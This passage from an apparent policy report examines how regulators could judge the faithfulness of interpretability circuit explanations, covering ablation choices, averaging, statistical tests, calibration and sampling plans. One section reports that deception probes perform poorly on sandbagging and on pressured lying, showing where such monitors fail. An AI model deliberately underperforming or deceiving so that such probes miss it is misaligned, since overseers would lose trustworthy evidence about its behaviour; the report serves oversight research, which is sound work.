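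Zero ablation can also give misleadingly high scores. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), one set of heads in a Llama model scored high on its own under zero ablation, but removing it did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. According to the paper, a high score can reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads. Resample ablation can be too lenient as well. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), good scores were much easier to get with resample ablation than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. If the rule doesn't specify which ablation to use, developers have a reason to pick whichever one favors their circuit.

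### Components, connections and positions

An analyst can ablate whole components (nodes) or single connections between them (edges). Ablating an attention head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating one edge from that head changes what only one later component receives.

The indirect object circuit is a list of connections, but its discoverers tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores were substantially higher. The circuit also specifies where in the sentence each head acts. Ablating at every position, without regard to those the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the score. The test that best matched the original hypothesis ablated connections and took the specified positions into account. Its median score was well over 100%, which Miller and colleagues found concerning.

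The docstring circuit had a similar problem. It too is a list of connections at specific positions, but its discoverers tested it by ablating heads at all positions. Miller and colleagues suggest that if the discoverers had ablated connections instead, they might have trusted the circuit less with resample ablation and more with mean ablation. Restricting the test to the specified positions gave low scores, which suggests that important computation was happening at other positions.

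What to ablate is one of the few choices with a right answer, because the test should match the claim. If the claim lists connections, the assessor should ablate connections, and if it names positions, the test should distinguish between positions.

### The altered prompts

Resample ablation needs an altered version of each prompt, and the alteration partly defines the task. For example, Mueller and colleagues note that if a name in an indirect object prompt is replaced with a random one, the circuit only has to account for choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name. MIB therefore fixes the altered version of every prompt in advance.

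The sports players circuit shows how large the effect can be. Each altered prompt names an athlete from a different sport, so resample ablation gives the model evidence for a wrong answer. Under resample ablation, both the circuit and the fully ablated model got 0% of the answers right. Under mean ablation, the fully ablated model got about 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports, and the circuit did far better than before. Miller and colleagues point out that this does not refute the original study, which looked for where the model recalls the fact and never claimed a complete circuit.

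Smaller details also affect the score. For the indirect object circuit, the score under mean ablation rose steadily with the number of altered prompts in the average. It was also higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary ... John") than when it came second ("Mary and John ... John"). A developer who happened to use more prompts of the first kind would report a higher score for the same circuit.

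### Averaging over prompts

The researchers who found the indirect object circuit averaged the score differences over all prompts and then divided, which gives a ratio of averages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does the same. Other researchers calculate a ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. The two methods can give very different results.

| | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
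|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Average | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The ratio of averages is 1.9 / 2.1 ≈ 0.90, but the average of the ratios is 1.9. The model's preference is close to zero on the second prompt, so a small change there produces a threefold ratio. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores for the indirect object circuit when they averaged ratios, and a few individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

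The ratio of averages is the safer main figure to report, but it hides how much the circuit's scores vary from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the indirect object scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they ask researchers to report the worst case as well.

### Scores above 1

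*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies how two models read temporarily ambiguous sentences. "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was", if the bill begins a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" has a similar ambiguity. The paper's circuits consist of features, which are pieces of internal activity that are easier to interpret than single components. The paper reports faithfulness scores for these circuits.

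| Model | "After the politician signed the bill" | "The guitarist knew the song" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 3.48 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The lowest score, 0.07, means that the circuit recovered only 7% of the gap between the fully ablated model and the full model. The highest, 3.48, means that the circuit's preference, measured from the fully ablated model, was about three and a half times the full model's. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit probably left out many features that favour the opposite reading, so nothing offset the preference when those features were ablated. As they added weaker features to the circuit, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. Getting close took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many for them to label by hand.

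If a rule required only a score of at least 0.9, the circuit that scored 3.48 would pass, even though its discoverers say it is missing important parts. The regulator therefore needs a range, such as 0.9 to 1.1, which all four circuits would fail. Still, when Hanna and Mueller switched the features they could interpret on or off, the model's preference between the two readings shifted as they had predicted, while switching random features did nothing. That supports a claim that these features influence the model's reading, but not that they are the whole mechanism.

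A window on the average is still not enough, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit that scores 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half averages 1 but matches the model on none of them. The regulator could also require a minimum share of individual prompts to fall within a wider window. Ratios are unstable on prompts where the model has almost no preference, so the assessor should compare the raw differences for those.

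The scores above also depend on parts of the model that the circuit included automatically. Hanna and Mueller left all the features in the earliest layers intact, whether or not their search had selected them, because those layers mostly detect which words are present. This was sensible, but a circuit is easier to make faithful when three layers are left intact than when none are, so a filing has to list any such layers.

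### Scores the search has already used

Any circuit will reach a faithfulness score of 1 if the analyst keeps adding to it, since the whole model reproduces itself perfectly. Some researchers use this to decide how large a circuit should be. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuits that four small models use to detect mistakes in simple arithmetic. For each of eight templates, they used 5,000 pairs of prompts to rank the model's connections by importance. They started with the top 100 connections and added the next 20 at a time until faithfulness, measured on another 1,000 pairs, was between 99% and 101%.

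This is a reasonable way to find a small circuit, and the circuits it found had between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. But the final score is not independent evidence that the circuit is right, because the search could end only with a score in the target range, which includes 100%. A circuit with 900 connections had 41 chances to reach that range, all on the same 1,000 pairs, so some of the agreement may be specific to those pairs. To get an independent score, the researchers would have to freeze the circuit and test it on prompts not used in the search.

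Scores are more informative when they were not targets. Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested the 49 connections shared by their circuits for two types of error in one of the models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B. These connections scored about 79% on one type and 83% on the other. In the model's mathematical version, the circuits shared only 20 connections, which scored about 47%.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also kept only the prompt pairs that the model had classified correctly, which for Qwen-2.5-1.5B was about 60% of them. This filter makes sense for studying how a model detects errors. In a filing about refusals, though, it would remove every prompt on which the model helped with a weapon, and those are the prompts a regulator would most want to see.

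### Attempts at a standard

MIB is the most developed attempt to make faithfulness scores comparable. It fixes the tasks, the altered prompts and the formula, and withholds a set of test prompts from developers of search methods. For the indirect object task, the withheld prompts contain names and objects that do not appear in the public test or training data.

MIB scores methods for finding circuits rather than individual circuits. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they defined two summary scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and it rewards components that improve performance on the task. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises overshooting as well as falling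 short, and 0 is best. They recommend the distance for explaining everything the model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour. The distance also suits a regulator better, because the performance ratio, on which one method reached 3.20, can reward circuits for exceeding the model they are meant to explain.

A good score can depend heavily on the test conditions. In GPT-2 small, one fast search method had a distance of 0.03 on the indirect object task when it used resample ablation and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues had expected this, because the benchmark itself tests with resample ablation. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit. Exact patching of each connection, which had the best distance in GPT-2 small (0.02), did worse than chance at identifying that circuit. Exact patching is slow, so it may have been run on too few prompts, but the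 result is still a reason not to treat a good score in one model as proof that a method finds the right parts in another.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits and made notable gains, and the leaderboard stayed open afterwards. On the indirect object task, one of the new methods had a distance of 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. The largest model in the benchmark has 8 billion parameters. MIB ranks methods but does not set a passing score.

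MIB's circuit scores also cover only part of what a filing would claim. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that these scores measure whether a method has located the circuit, and that testing explanations of what each part does remains much less developed. If a filing states that certain heads detect a repeated name, a good score supports the choice of heads but not the explanation of what they do.

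Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that better benchmarks will not remove every disagreement. They studied explanations that point to parts of a model's input, such as the entries in a loan application, and showed that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They think this happens mostly because explanations often leave their claims about the model unclear, not because of measurement error. An explanation is faithful if its claim is accurate, but a list of important inputs could mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it.

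The framework divides each criterion into three choices: which comparisons to make, what counts as a good result in each, and how to combine the results. It covers tests that change a model's input, so it applies to circuits only by analogy, though the analogy is close. The comparisons correspond to the ablation and altered prompts, the definition of a good result corresponds to the formula, and the way of combining results corresponds to the averaging.

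Shanklin and colleagues take their case study from lending, where the law already requires accurate explanations. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select those reasons from a model. The method divides the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors, then selects the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points of risk, though neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points evenly, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than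 correcting either of the listed factors.

Whether that notice is faithful depends on its purpose. The method is defensible if the notice is meant to divide responsibility for the decision, but if it is meant to help applicants find errors worth correcting, it leaves out the most useful information. Removing one factor at a time would not always work either, because when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, removing just one changes nothing. A backup route can hide the importance of a circuit in much the same way. The regulator should therefore state what the explanation is for and choose a measurement that suits that purpose.

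### What the rule has to specify

Regulators need to fix one procedure so that filings can be compared. Doing so does not show that a conclusion would hold under a different reasonable procedure, which Mahale tested using 15,840 specifications, and it gives developers a known target to train towards. The table lists the settings a regulator would need to specify, with an example for the biological weapons filing.

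| Setting | What to decide | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Components or connections, how finely to divide them, and at which positions in the text | Connections between heads and MLPs, at all positions |
| Free parts | What stays intact even if it is outside the circuit | Only the step that turns words into numbers |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean or resample, and the size of any reference set | Activity from the paired altered prompt |
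| Altered prompts | How each one differs from the original, and who writes them | A harmless request on the same subject, written by the assessor |
| Direction | Whether to ablate the circuit or everything else | Both, as separate tests of necessity and sufficiency |
| Output measure | Which outputs to compare | Score for declining minus score for complying |
| Formula | How to turn the outputs into a score, and from what baseline | Share of the gap recovered, with the fully ablated model as 0 |
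| Averaging | Ratio of averages or average of ratios | Ratio of averages, with the spread over single prompts |
| Excluded prompts | Whether to drop prompts on which the model does not show the behaviour | None dropped, and failures to decline listed separately |
| Circuit size | The largest share of the model a circuit may include | A limit fixed before the search |
| Test data | Which prompts produce the official score | New prompts, after the developer has frozen the circuit |
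| Controls | What the circuit has to beat | 100 random circuits of the same size |
| Passing range | A lower and an upper limit | A window around 1, plus a minimum share of single prompts within a wider one |

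## Choosing the cutoff

After fixing these settings, the regulator must still choose the number, since "a window around 1" could mean 0.9 to 1.1 or 0.6 to 1.4. It could require a circuit to do better than random ones, or find the score that separates true from false explanations in models whose workings researchers already know. It could also base the cutoff on the harm that each kind of error would do, or on the best published results. The regulator must also decide who carries the burden of proof, because the same data can pass if the assessor has to show that an explanation is wrong but fail if the developer has to show that it is right.

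### Beating chance

A score of 0.80 is hard to judge without knowing what a random circuit would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed five statistical tests, two of which directly compare a circuit with random ones. Each test starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the data make it implausible. They set the significance level at 0.05, so a test should reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

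| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit does better than the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | do not refute it |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores | do not refute it |
| Minimality | Removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing 90% of irrelevant ones | do not refute it |
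| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | refute it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | refute it |

To test independence, the analyst shuffles the full model's scores across prompts and checks whether the real pairing shows a stronger relationship than the shuffled ones. The minimality test requires irrelevant connections for comparison. Shi and colleagues created these by adding a random path to the circuit, then removed one connection from that path and recorded how much the output changed.

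For the last two tests, they built 100 random circuits by tracing random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit reached the chosen size. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100. Beating 95 is not enough, because a circuit that is better than only 90% of random circuits would beat 95 or more about 6% of the time.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, the known circuits of small models compiled from short programs. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Two of these were the indirect object and docstring circuits. The third was an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next piece is "ley"). The fourth was the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with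 a number above 73.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The discovered circuits were far from equivalent to the full model. The indirect object circuit did better than the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did better on 3% to 10%. The docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but that result is doubtful because, according to the paper's appendix, fewer than half of its connections matter significantly more than the irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

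All four discovered circuits still beat chance. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. All four also passed the partial necessity test against random circuits drawn from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed it against circuits drawn from the whole model. Oddly, when the replacement activity came from altered prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the greater-than or indirect object circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

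Comparison with chance takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the true mechanism. The software Shi and colleagues released can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor. But the comparison sets a low standard, since a circuit can pass when half of its connections are unnecessary. Passing also doesn't show that the circuit is the only good candidate. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a model that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments, and identifies a circuit of six attention heads out of 16. The circuit did better than 192 of 200 random sets of six heads, and the other eight sets performed at least as well as the circuit. That result would easily satisfy the sufficiency test, but an assessor would want to know about those eight sets if a filing claimed that these particular heads produce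 the behaviour.

Besides random circuits in a trained model, another sensible baseline is a copy of the model with random weights, which contains no learned mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the whole method on such a copy. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. Many interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, have likewise produced plausible explanations of random networks. A regulator could reject any method that does this, but the paper calls correcting such errors "a low bar". Mahale similarly found that discovered circuits agreed on where in the model the behaviour sits more often than random circuits of equal size did, but 27% of pairs of discovered circuits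 still disagreed.

### Calibrating on known mechanisms

Random explanations are less of a risk to a regulator than wrong ones that look right. To set a cutoff that excludes plausible but wrong explanations, the regulator needs models whose correct explanations are already known. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that a test of circuits can be trusted only if it distinguishes true circuits from false ones in practice. Compiled models, like the two that Shi and colleagues used, have known circuits, but their weights look nothing like those of trained models. *InterpBench* therefore trains small models to implement a chosen circuit while keeping their weights and internal activity close to those of ordinary models.

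An assessor could use such models to measure both error rates, which a comparison with chance does not provide. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assessor scores 20 true circuits and 200 wrong ones of the same sizes. At a cutoff of 0.88, 10 of the wrong circuits pass and three of the true ones fail, so the false acceptance rate is 5% and the false rejection rate is 15%.

This works only if true circuits generally score higher than wrong ones, and sometimes they don't. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the known circuits of ten *InterpBench* models and four published circuits from pretrained language models. They made same-sized variants of each circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them. For each pair of circuits, they checked which one more often gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts, and whether that circuit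 also had the better faithfulness score. Their main faithfulness score was KL divergence.

Under resample ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 0% to 9% of comparisons with the known circuit, depending on the *InterpBench* model. Under zero ablation, the range was 0% to 77%. In one model, zero ablation led to the wrong choice in 72% of comparisons, and the higher-scoring circuit matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The known circuit matched almost all of those answers, so a gap that large means wrong circuits scored higher than the known one. No cutoff on that score could accept the known circuit and reject those wrong ones. In the same model, resample ablation led to the wrong choice in 1.1% of comparisons, and the higher-scoring circuit matched the full model's answers 0.07 percentage points less often on average.

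Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the ablation itself. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs that the circuit receives, and some wrong circuits happen to perform better with the changed inputs. They selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. Changing the scoring formula helped less. Three different scores all ranked the worse circuit higher in 14,864 comparisons of altered *InterpBench* circuits, about 3% of the total.

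These results give a regulator good reason to calibrate the measurement before trusting any cutoff, and to avoid zero ablation unless it performs well. But they don't show which ablation is best. Geng and colleagues decided which circuit was better by running both with resample ablation, which probably favors scores that use the same method. They also judged circuits by their answers, and two circuits can give the same answers by different mechanisms.

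A calibrated cutoff may also transfer poorly to larger models. Geng and colleagues measured higher error rates for automatically found circuits in the pretrained language models than in the *InterpBench* models: 18% against 9% with resample ablation, and 41% against 29% with zero ablation. The tasks also differed, so the type of model may not explain the whole gap. Still, a cutoff that admits 5% of wrong explanations in small purpose-built models could admit considerably more in a commercial one. Calibrating directly on pretrained models is hard because nobody knows their true circuits for certain. For example, the published docstring circuit gave the full model's answer on only 34% of the new prompts.

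### Working back from harm

Calibration can estimate the error rates at each cutoff, but the regulator still has to decide which rates are acceptable. In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a procedure based on risk management in finance. The user of a model first lists what could go wrong in a specific application, then decides how much risk to tolerate and expresses that as acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. The user then scores a set of examples with known labels, finds the threshold that gives those rates, and checks it on held-out examples.

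Sarmah and colleagues demonstrate this with a score that is also called faithfulness but measures whether a chatbot's answer agrees with the documents it retrieved. Their examples come from a public collection of about 15,000 answers that people labelled as hallucinated or not. The procedure would work equally well for circuits if a regulator had comparable labels, which the models with known mechanisms could supply. Sarmah and colleagues leave open how to measure an organisation's tolerance for risk, which is the hardest step for a regulator.

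The arithmetic is simple once someone has estimated the harms. In the earlier example of 100 filings, raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 stopped six more wrong explanations and rejected sixteen more right ones. The higher cutoff does less harm overall if

6 × (harm of a false acceptance) > 16 × (harm of a false rejection)

which is true when a false acceptance is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a false rejection. For a halted training run, the ratio could easily be in the hundreds. For the documentation of a low-stakes product, it could be below 1.

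The result also depends on the share of filings that are wrong, which that example assumed was 20 in 100. If only 5 in 100 are wrong and the error rates stay the same, raising the cutoff stops an average of 1.5 more wrong explanations per 100 filings and rejects 19 more right ones. A false acceptance would then have to be almost 13 times as harmful as a false rejection to justify the change. A regulator with no experience of such filings would have to guess the share that are wrong, and should probably recalculate after the first few dozen.

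The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a cutoff for generic drugs that rests openly on a judgement about harm. It approves a generic partly by comparing how much of the active ingredient reaches the blood with the amount from the original product, and the ratio usually has to be between 80% and 125%. According to the draft of FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), this range generally reflects a clinical judgement that a product outside it "should be denied market access". Doctors have long experience of what too much or too little of a drug does to patients. No one has comparable experience of what happens when an explanation of a model is 80% faithful instead of 90%, so a regulator choosing a cutoff this way would be relying on much weaker judgement. But it would have to state that judgement, which would allow others to dispute it.

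### Copying the best published results

Seth and Sankarapu take a more practical route in their voluntary pilot. Their protocol has six parts.

| Part | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer uses the claim form described earlier, which the verifier can check on unseen prompts. |
| Evidence | Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies the three results described earlier: a linear probe, an ablation, and a comparison before and after safety training. The ablation has to push refusals below a threshold. |
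| Floors | Before the evaluation, the verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores: a probe AUROC of at least 0.95, an ablation effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate, and a before-and-after difference above zero. The parties can agree on stricter values but not on weaker ones. |
| Reproduction | The verifier reruns the developer's published code in a trusted execution environment, a secure computing system that keeps the weights and training data sealed, and logs any deviation. |
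| Budget | The parties fix the amount of computation in advance, for example one day on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the verifier reports how much it used. |
| Publication | The verifier publishes the evidence, the thresholds and a verdict of reproduced, partially reproduced or not reproduced, whatever the outcome. |

AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen example of the behaviour higher than a randomly chosen example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The fixed budget is meant to stop the developer from inflating the amount of work and the verifier from searching indefinitely for a failure.

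Much of this would carry over well to a mandatory scheme, especially the rule that a contract cannot lower the floors. Published results also show developers that a score is attainable. But Seth and Sankarapu set the 0.95 floor just below the results of a single paper, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. They give no source for the 1.5 standard deviations, and their protocol doesn't link any of the three floors to the harm that a wrong result would cause.

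A probe that just meets the AUROC floor of 0.95 can still miss about half of deceptive responses. This happens if its scores for honest and deceptive responses form two bell curves of equal width and the operator allows false alarms on 1% of honest responses. The probes that inspired the floor caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at the same false alarm rate. A regulator concerned about missed deception should therefore set a minimum detection rate at a stated false alarm rate, because the AUROC doesn't determine either rate.

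The other two floors could be even weaker. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point across batches of prompts, an ablation that lowers the rate to 96.5% meets the floor of 1.5 standard deviations. The requirement that refusals fall below a threshold would help only if that threshold were low. A before-and-after difference of 0.001 would pass the floor of zero, even though random variation could easily produce it.

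Later work casts doubt on the 0.96 to 0.999 range itself. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of probe on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, using factual statements preceded by an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. With the original paper's instructions, the AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. It was 0.984 on a game in which prompts told the model to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and 0.374, worse than guessing, on cases where the prompt pressured the model into contradicting facts it knew.

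Choosing the best instructions for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, still far below the floor of 0.95. But probes trained on examples from the same set they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Whether a probe reaches the floor therefore seems to depend heavily on how closely its training examples resemble the verifier's. The pilot requires "held-out concealment scenarios" without saying how different they must be, so a verifier could pass or fail almost any probe depending on how strict it is. The probes also have different tasks, since the original ones detected deceptive responses and the pilot's predicts whether a prompt calls for a refusal.

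A cutoff taken from one paper's range of scores is a poor guide to tolerable risk, because it reflects what one method achieved on tests its developers chose. Published results are more useful for checking a cutoff that the regulator has already derived from potential harm and calibrated on known mechanisms. If no method has come close to the required score, the regulator can expect no filing to pass.

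### The burden of proof

The null hypothesis in Shi and colleagues' equivalence test is that the circuit matches the model to within a tolerance, and a circuit passes unless the data refute this. A developer with very little data can therefore pass easily. The indirect object circuit did better than the full model on 24% of prompts, well outside the permitted range of 40% to 60%. With only ten prompts, it would have passed about 73% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

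*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* explains that failing to find a difference between two things isn't necessarily evidence that they are equivalent. The remedy is to reverse the hypotheses, so that the test starts by assuming the circuit and the model differ by at least the tolerance, and the developer has to produce enough data to refute that. *The Role of Outcome Response Rate in Planning Biosimilar Studies* describes this kind of test for comparing the share of patients who respond to two biological medicines. It consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction in which the difference could be too large.

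For circuits, one test has to rule out a true share of 40% or less, and the other a true share of 60% or more. The table shows the outcomes of both versions at a significance level of 0.05, with p-values in brackets. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as unfavourable to the null hypothesis as the one observed, if that hypothesis is true. A p-value below 0.05 means that the circuit fails in the original version and passes in the reversed one.

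| Prompts on which the circuit did better | Original test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | Pass (0.18) | Fail (0.95) |
| 5 of 10 | Pass (1.00) | Fail (0.37) |
| 24 of 100 | Fail (below 0.01) | Fail (above 0.99) |
| 50 of 100 | Pass (1.00) | Pass (0.03) |

With ten prompts, the original test passes both circuits and the reversed test fails both, including the one with an even split. With 100 prompts, the two versions agree. Neither is ideal for a filing, because both count how often the circuit does better but ignore by how much. A circuit that copies the model exactly never does better, so the count cannot be used for it. Shi and colleagues ran into this problem with the synthetic circuits, which they treated as passing by design.

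Drug regulators avoid the problem by testing the size of the difference. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes a typical study, in which 18 to 60 healthy volunteers take both the generic and the original drug at different times, half of them in each order. Researchers measure the drug's concentration in the blood after each dose and calculate the ratio between the two products. The products count as equivalent if the entire 90% confidence interval for the average ratio lies between 80% and 125%, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. These limits are symmetrical as ratios, since 1 / 0.80 = 1.25. FDA has recommended this approach since 1992. Its current guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), replaced guidance from 2001.

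The same procedure applies to a faithfulness score. In an invented example, the regulator requires a score between 0.9 and 1.1, and a circuit scores 0.95. For simplicity, the score is an average over prompts, and scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3. The developer could file results from 25 prompts or from 400.

| | 25 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence interval | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
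| Rule: no significant difference from 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Rule: whole interval between 0.9 and 1.1 | Fail | Pass |

Collecting more data hurts the developer under the first rule, because 400 prompts are enough to show that the score is slightly below 1, but helps under the second, where the regulator has already decided that a small shortfall is acceptable. The width of the window still matters, because the filing with 25 prompts would also pass under the limits for generic drugs, 0.80 to 1.25. A regulator should therefore check whether those limits suit circuits before adopting them.

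Reversing the test limits false acceptance but leaves the developer to control false rejection. If the true score lies at the edge of the window, the chance of passing is at most about 5%, however little data the developer files. A developer whose explanation is right can still fail by testing too few prompts. FDA recommends enough subjects to give an equivalence study at least an 80% chance of success, with usable data from at least 12 in the main study. Nuclear engineers put a similar burden on the applicant by requiring 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes stay within a limit.

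The independence and minimality tests have the same weakness as the original equivalence test. For independence, the regulator would have to state how much of a relationship with the full model's scores may remain after the circuit is removed, since no amount of data can prove that there is none. For minimality, Shi and colleagues also divide the significance level by the number of connections they test to avoid false alarms, so a connection in a 1,000-connection circuit counts as unnecessary only if its p-value is below 0.00005. A developer could therefore make each connection harder to reject as unnecessary by filing a larger circuit, which is another reason to fix a maximum size in advance.

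## Choosing which behaviours to test, and how many

A developer of a large model is likely to claim more than one circuit. Suppose a developer uses an automated search to find circuits for 2,000 behaviours, each a type of request that the model declines, and includes them all in its filing. An assessor can't test every one, so the regulator needs a rule for picking a sample and for deciding what the sample establishes about the rest.

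### The population and the draw

The result of a random sample applies only to the population it came from, so the regulator has to define that population before testing starts. Manufacturers call this population a lot, which the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines as a quantity of product accumulated under conditions considered uniform. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US military testers, likewise limits the method to a task repeated under the same conditions. For a filing, those conditions are the model version and context named in the claim.

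If the developer writes the list of behaviours, it may leave out every behaviour for which the search found no good circuit, and a random sample of the remaining behaviours can't reveal the omission. The assessor could instead compile the list from incident reports, usage logs and published categories of misuse. Whoever writes the list also has to decide how finely to divide behaviours. "Declines requests about pathogens" could be one entry or fifty, and splitting a behaviour that is easy to explain into fifty entries makes the whole list look better explained.

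Sampling behaviours at random from a list gives each one the same weight. If 95% of the listed behaviours have good explanations, the other 5% could still account for half of user requests. A regulator interested in typical use could sample conversations from usage logs, where common requests appear more often. The list is the better source for rare and catastrophic requests, because a million logged conversations might not include one.

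The assessor should draw the behaviours at random after the developer has frozen the circuits, so that the developer cannot know beforehand which behaviours will be tested. If the developer files a search method instead of finished circuits, the assessor can freeze the method, draw the behaviours and then run the method on them.

### Sample size and allowed failures

An acceptance sampling plan consists of a sample size, n, and an acceptance number, c, which is the most failures the sample may contain. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a circuit gives a different answer from the full model on fewer than 1% of prompts. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the probability of no failures in 299 independent prompts would be

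0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

A circuit at or above the 1% limit would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. With 298 prompts, a circuit exactly at the limit would pass just over 5% of the time.

The regulator can allow some failures if the sample is larger. When the true failure rate is p, the probability of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to c

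where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. To give the same protection at 1%, a plan that allows one failure needs 473 prompts, and a plan that allows two needs 628. Plotting the probability of passing against the true failure rate gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. The table shows points on the curves for these plans.

| True failure rate | 299 prompts, no failures | 473 prompts, up to 1 | 628 prompts, up to 2 |
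|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three plans protect the regulator equally well against a circuit that fails on 1% of prompts, but they differ in how often they reject good circuits. If a circuit fails on only 0.1% of prompts, a tenth of the limit, the smallest plan rejects it about 26% of the time and the largest about 3% of the time. The extra 329 prompts mainly benefit the developer, who might reasonably be asked to pay for them.

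Truett recommends choosing two failure rates, one that should pass and one that should fail, and setting a risk of error for each. If a system should pass at a 10% failure rate and fail at 20%, with a 10% risk of error either way, the plan is 86 trials with up to 12 failures allowed. Military testers have often set only one rate, and Truett shows that good suppliers can then often fail. With a 10% limit and 50 trials, a system with a 5% failure rate has a 54% chance of passing if the plan allows two failures, and a 28% chance if it allows one.

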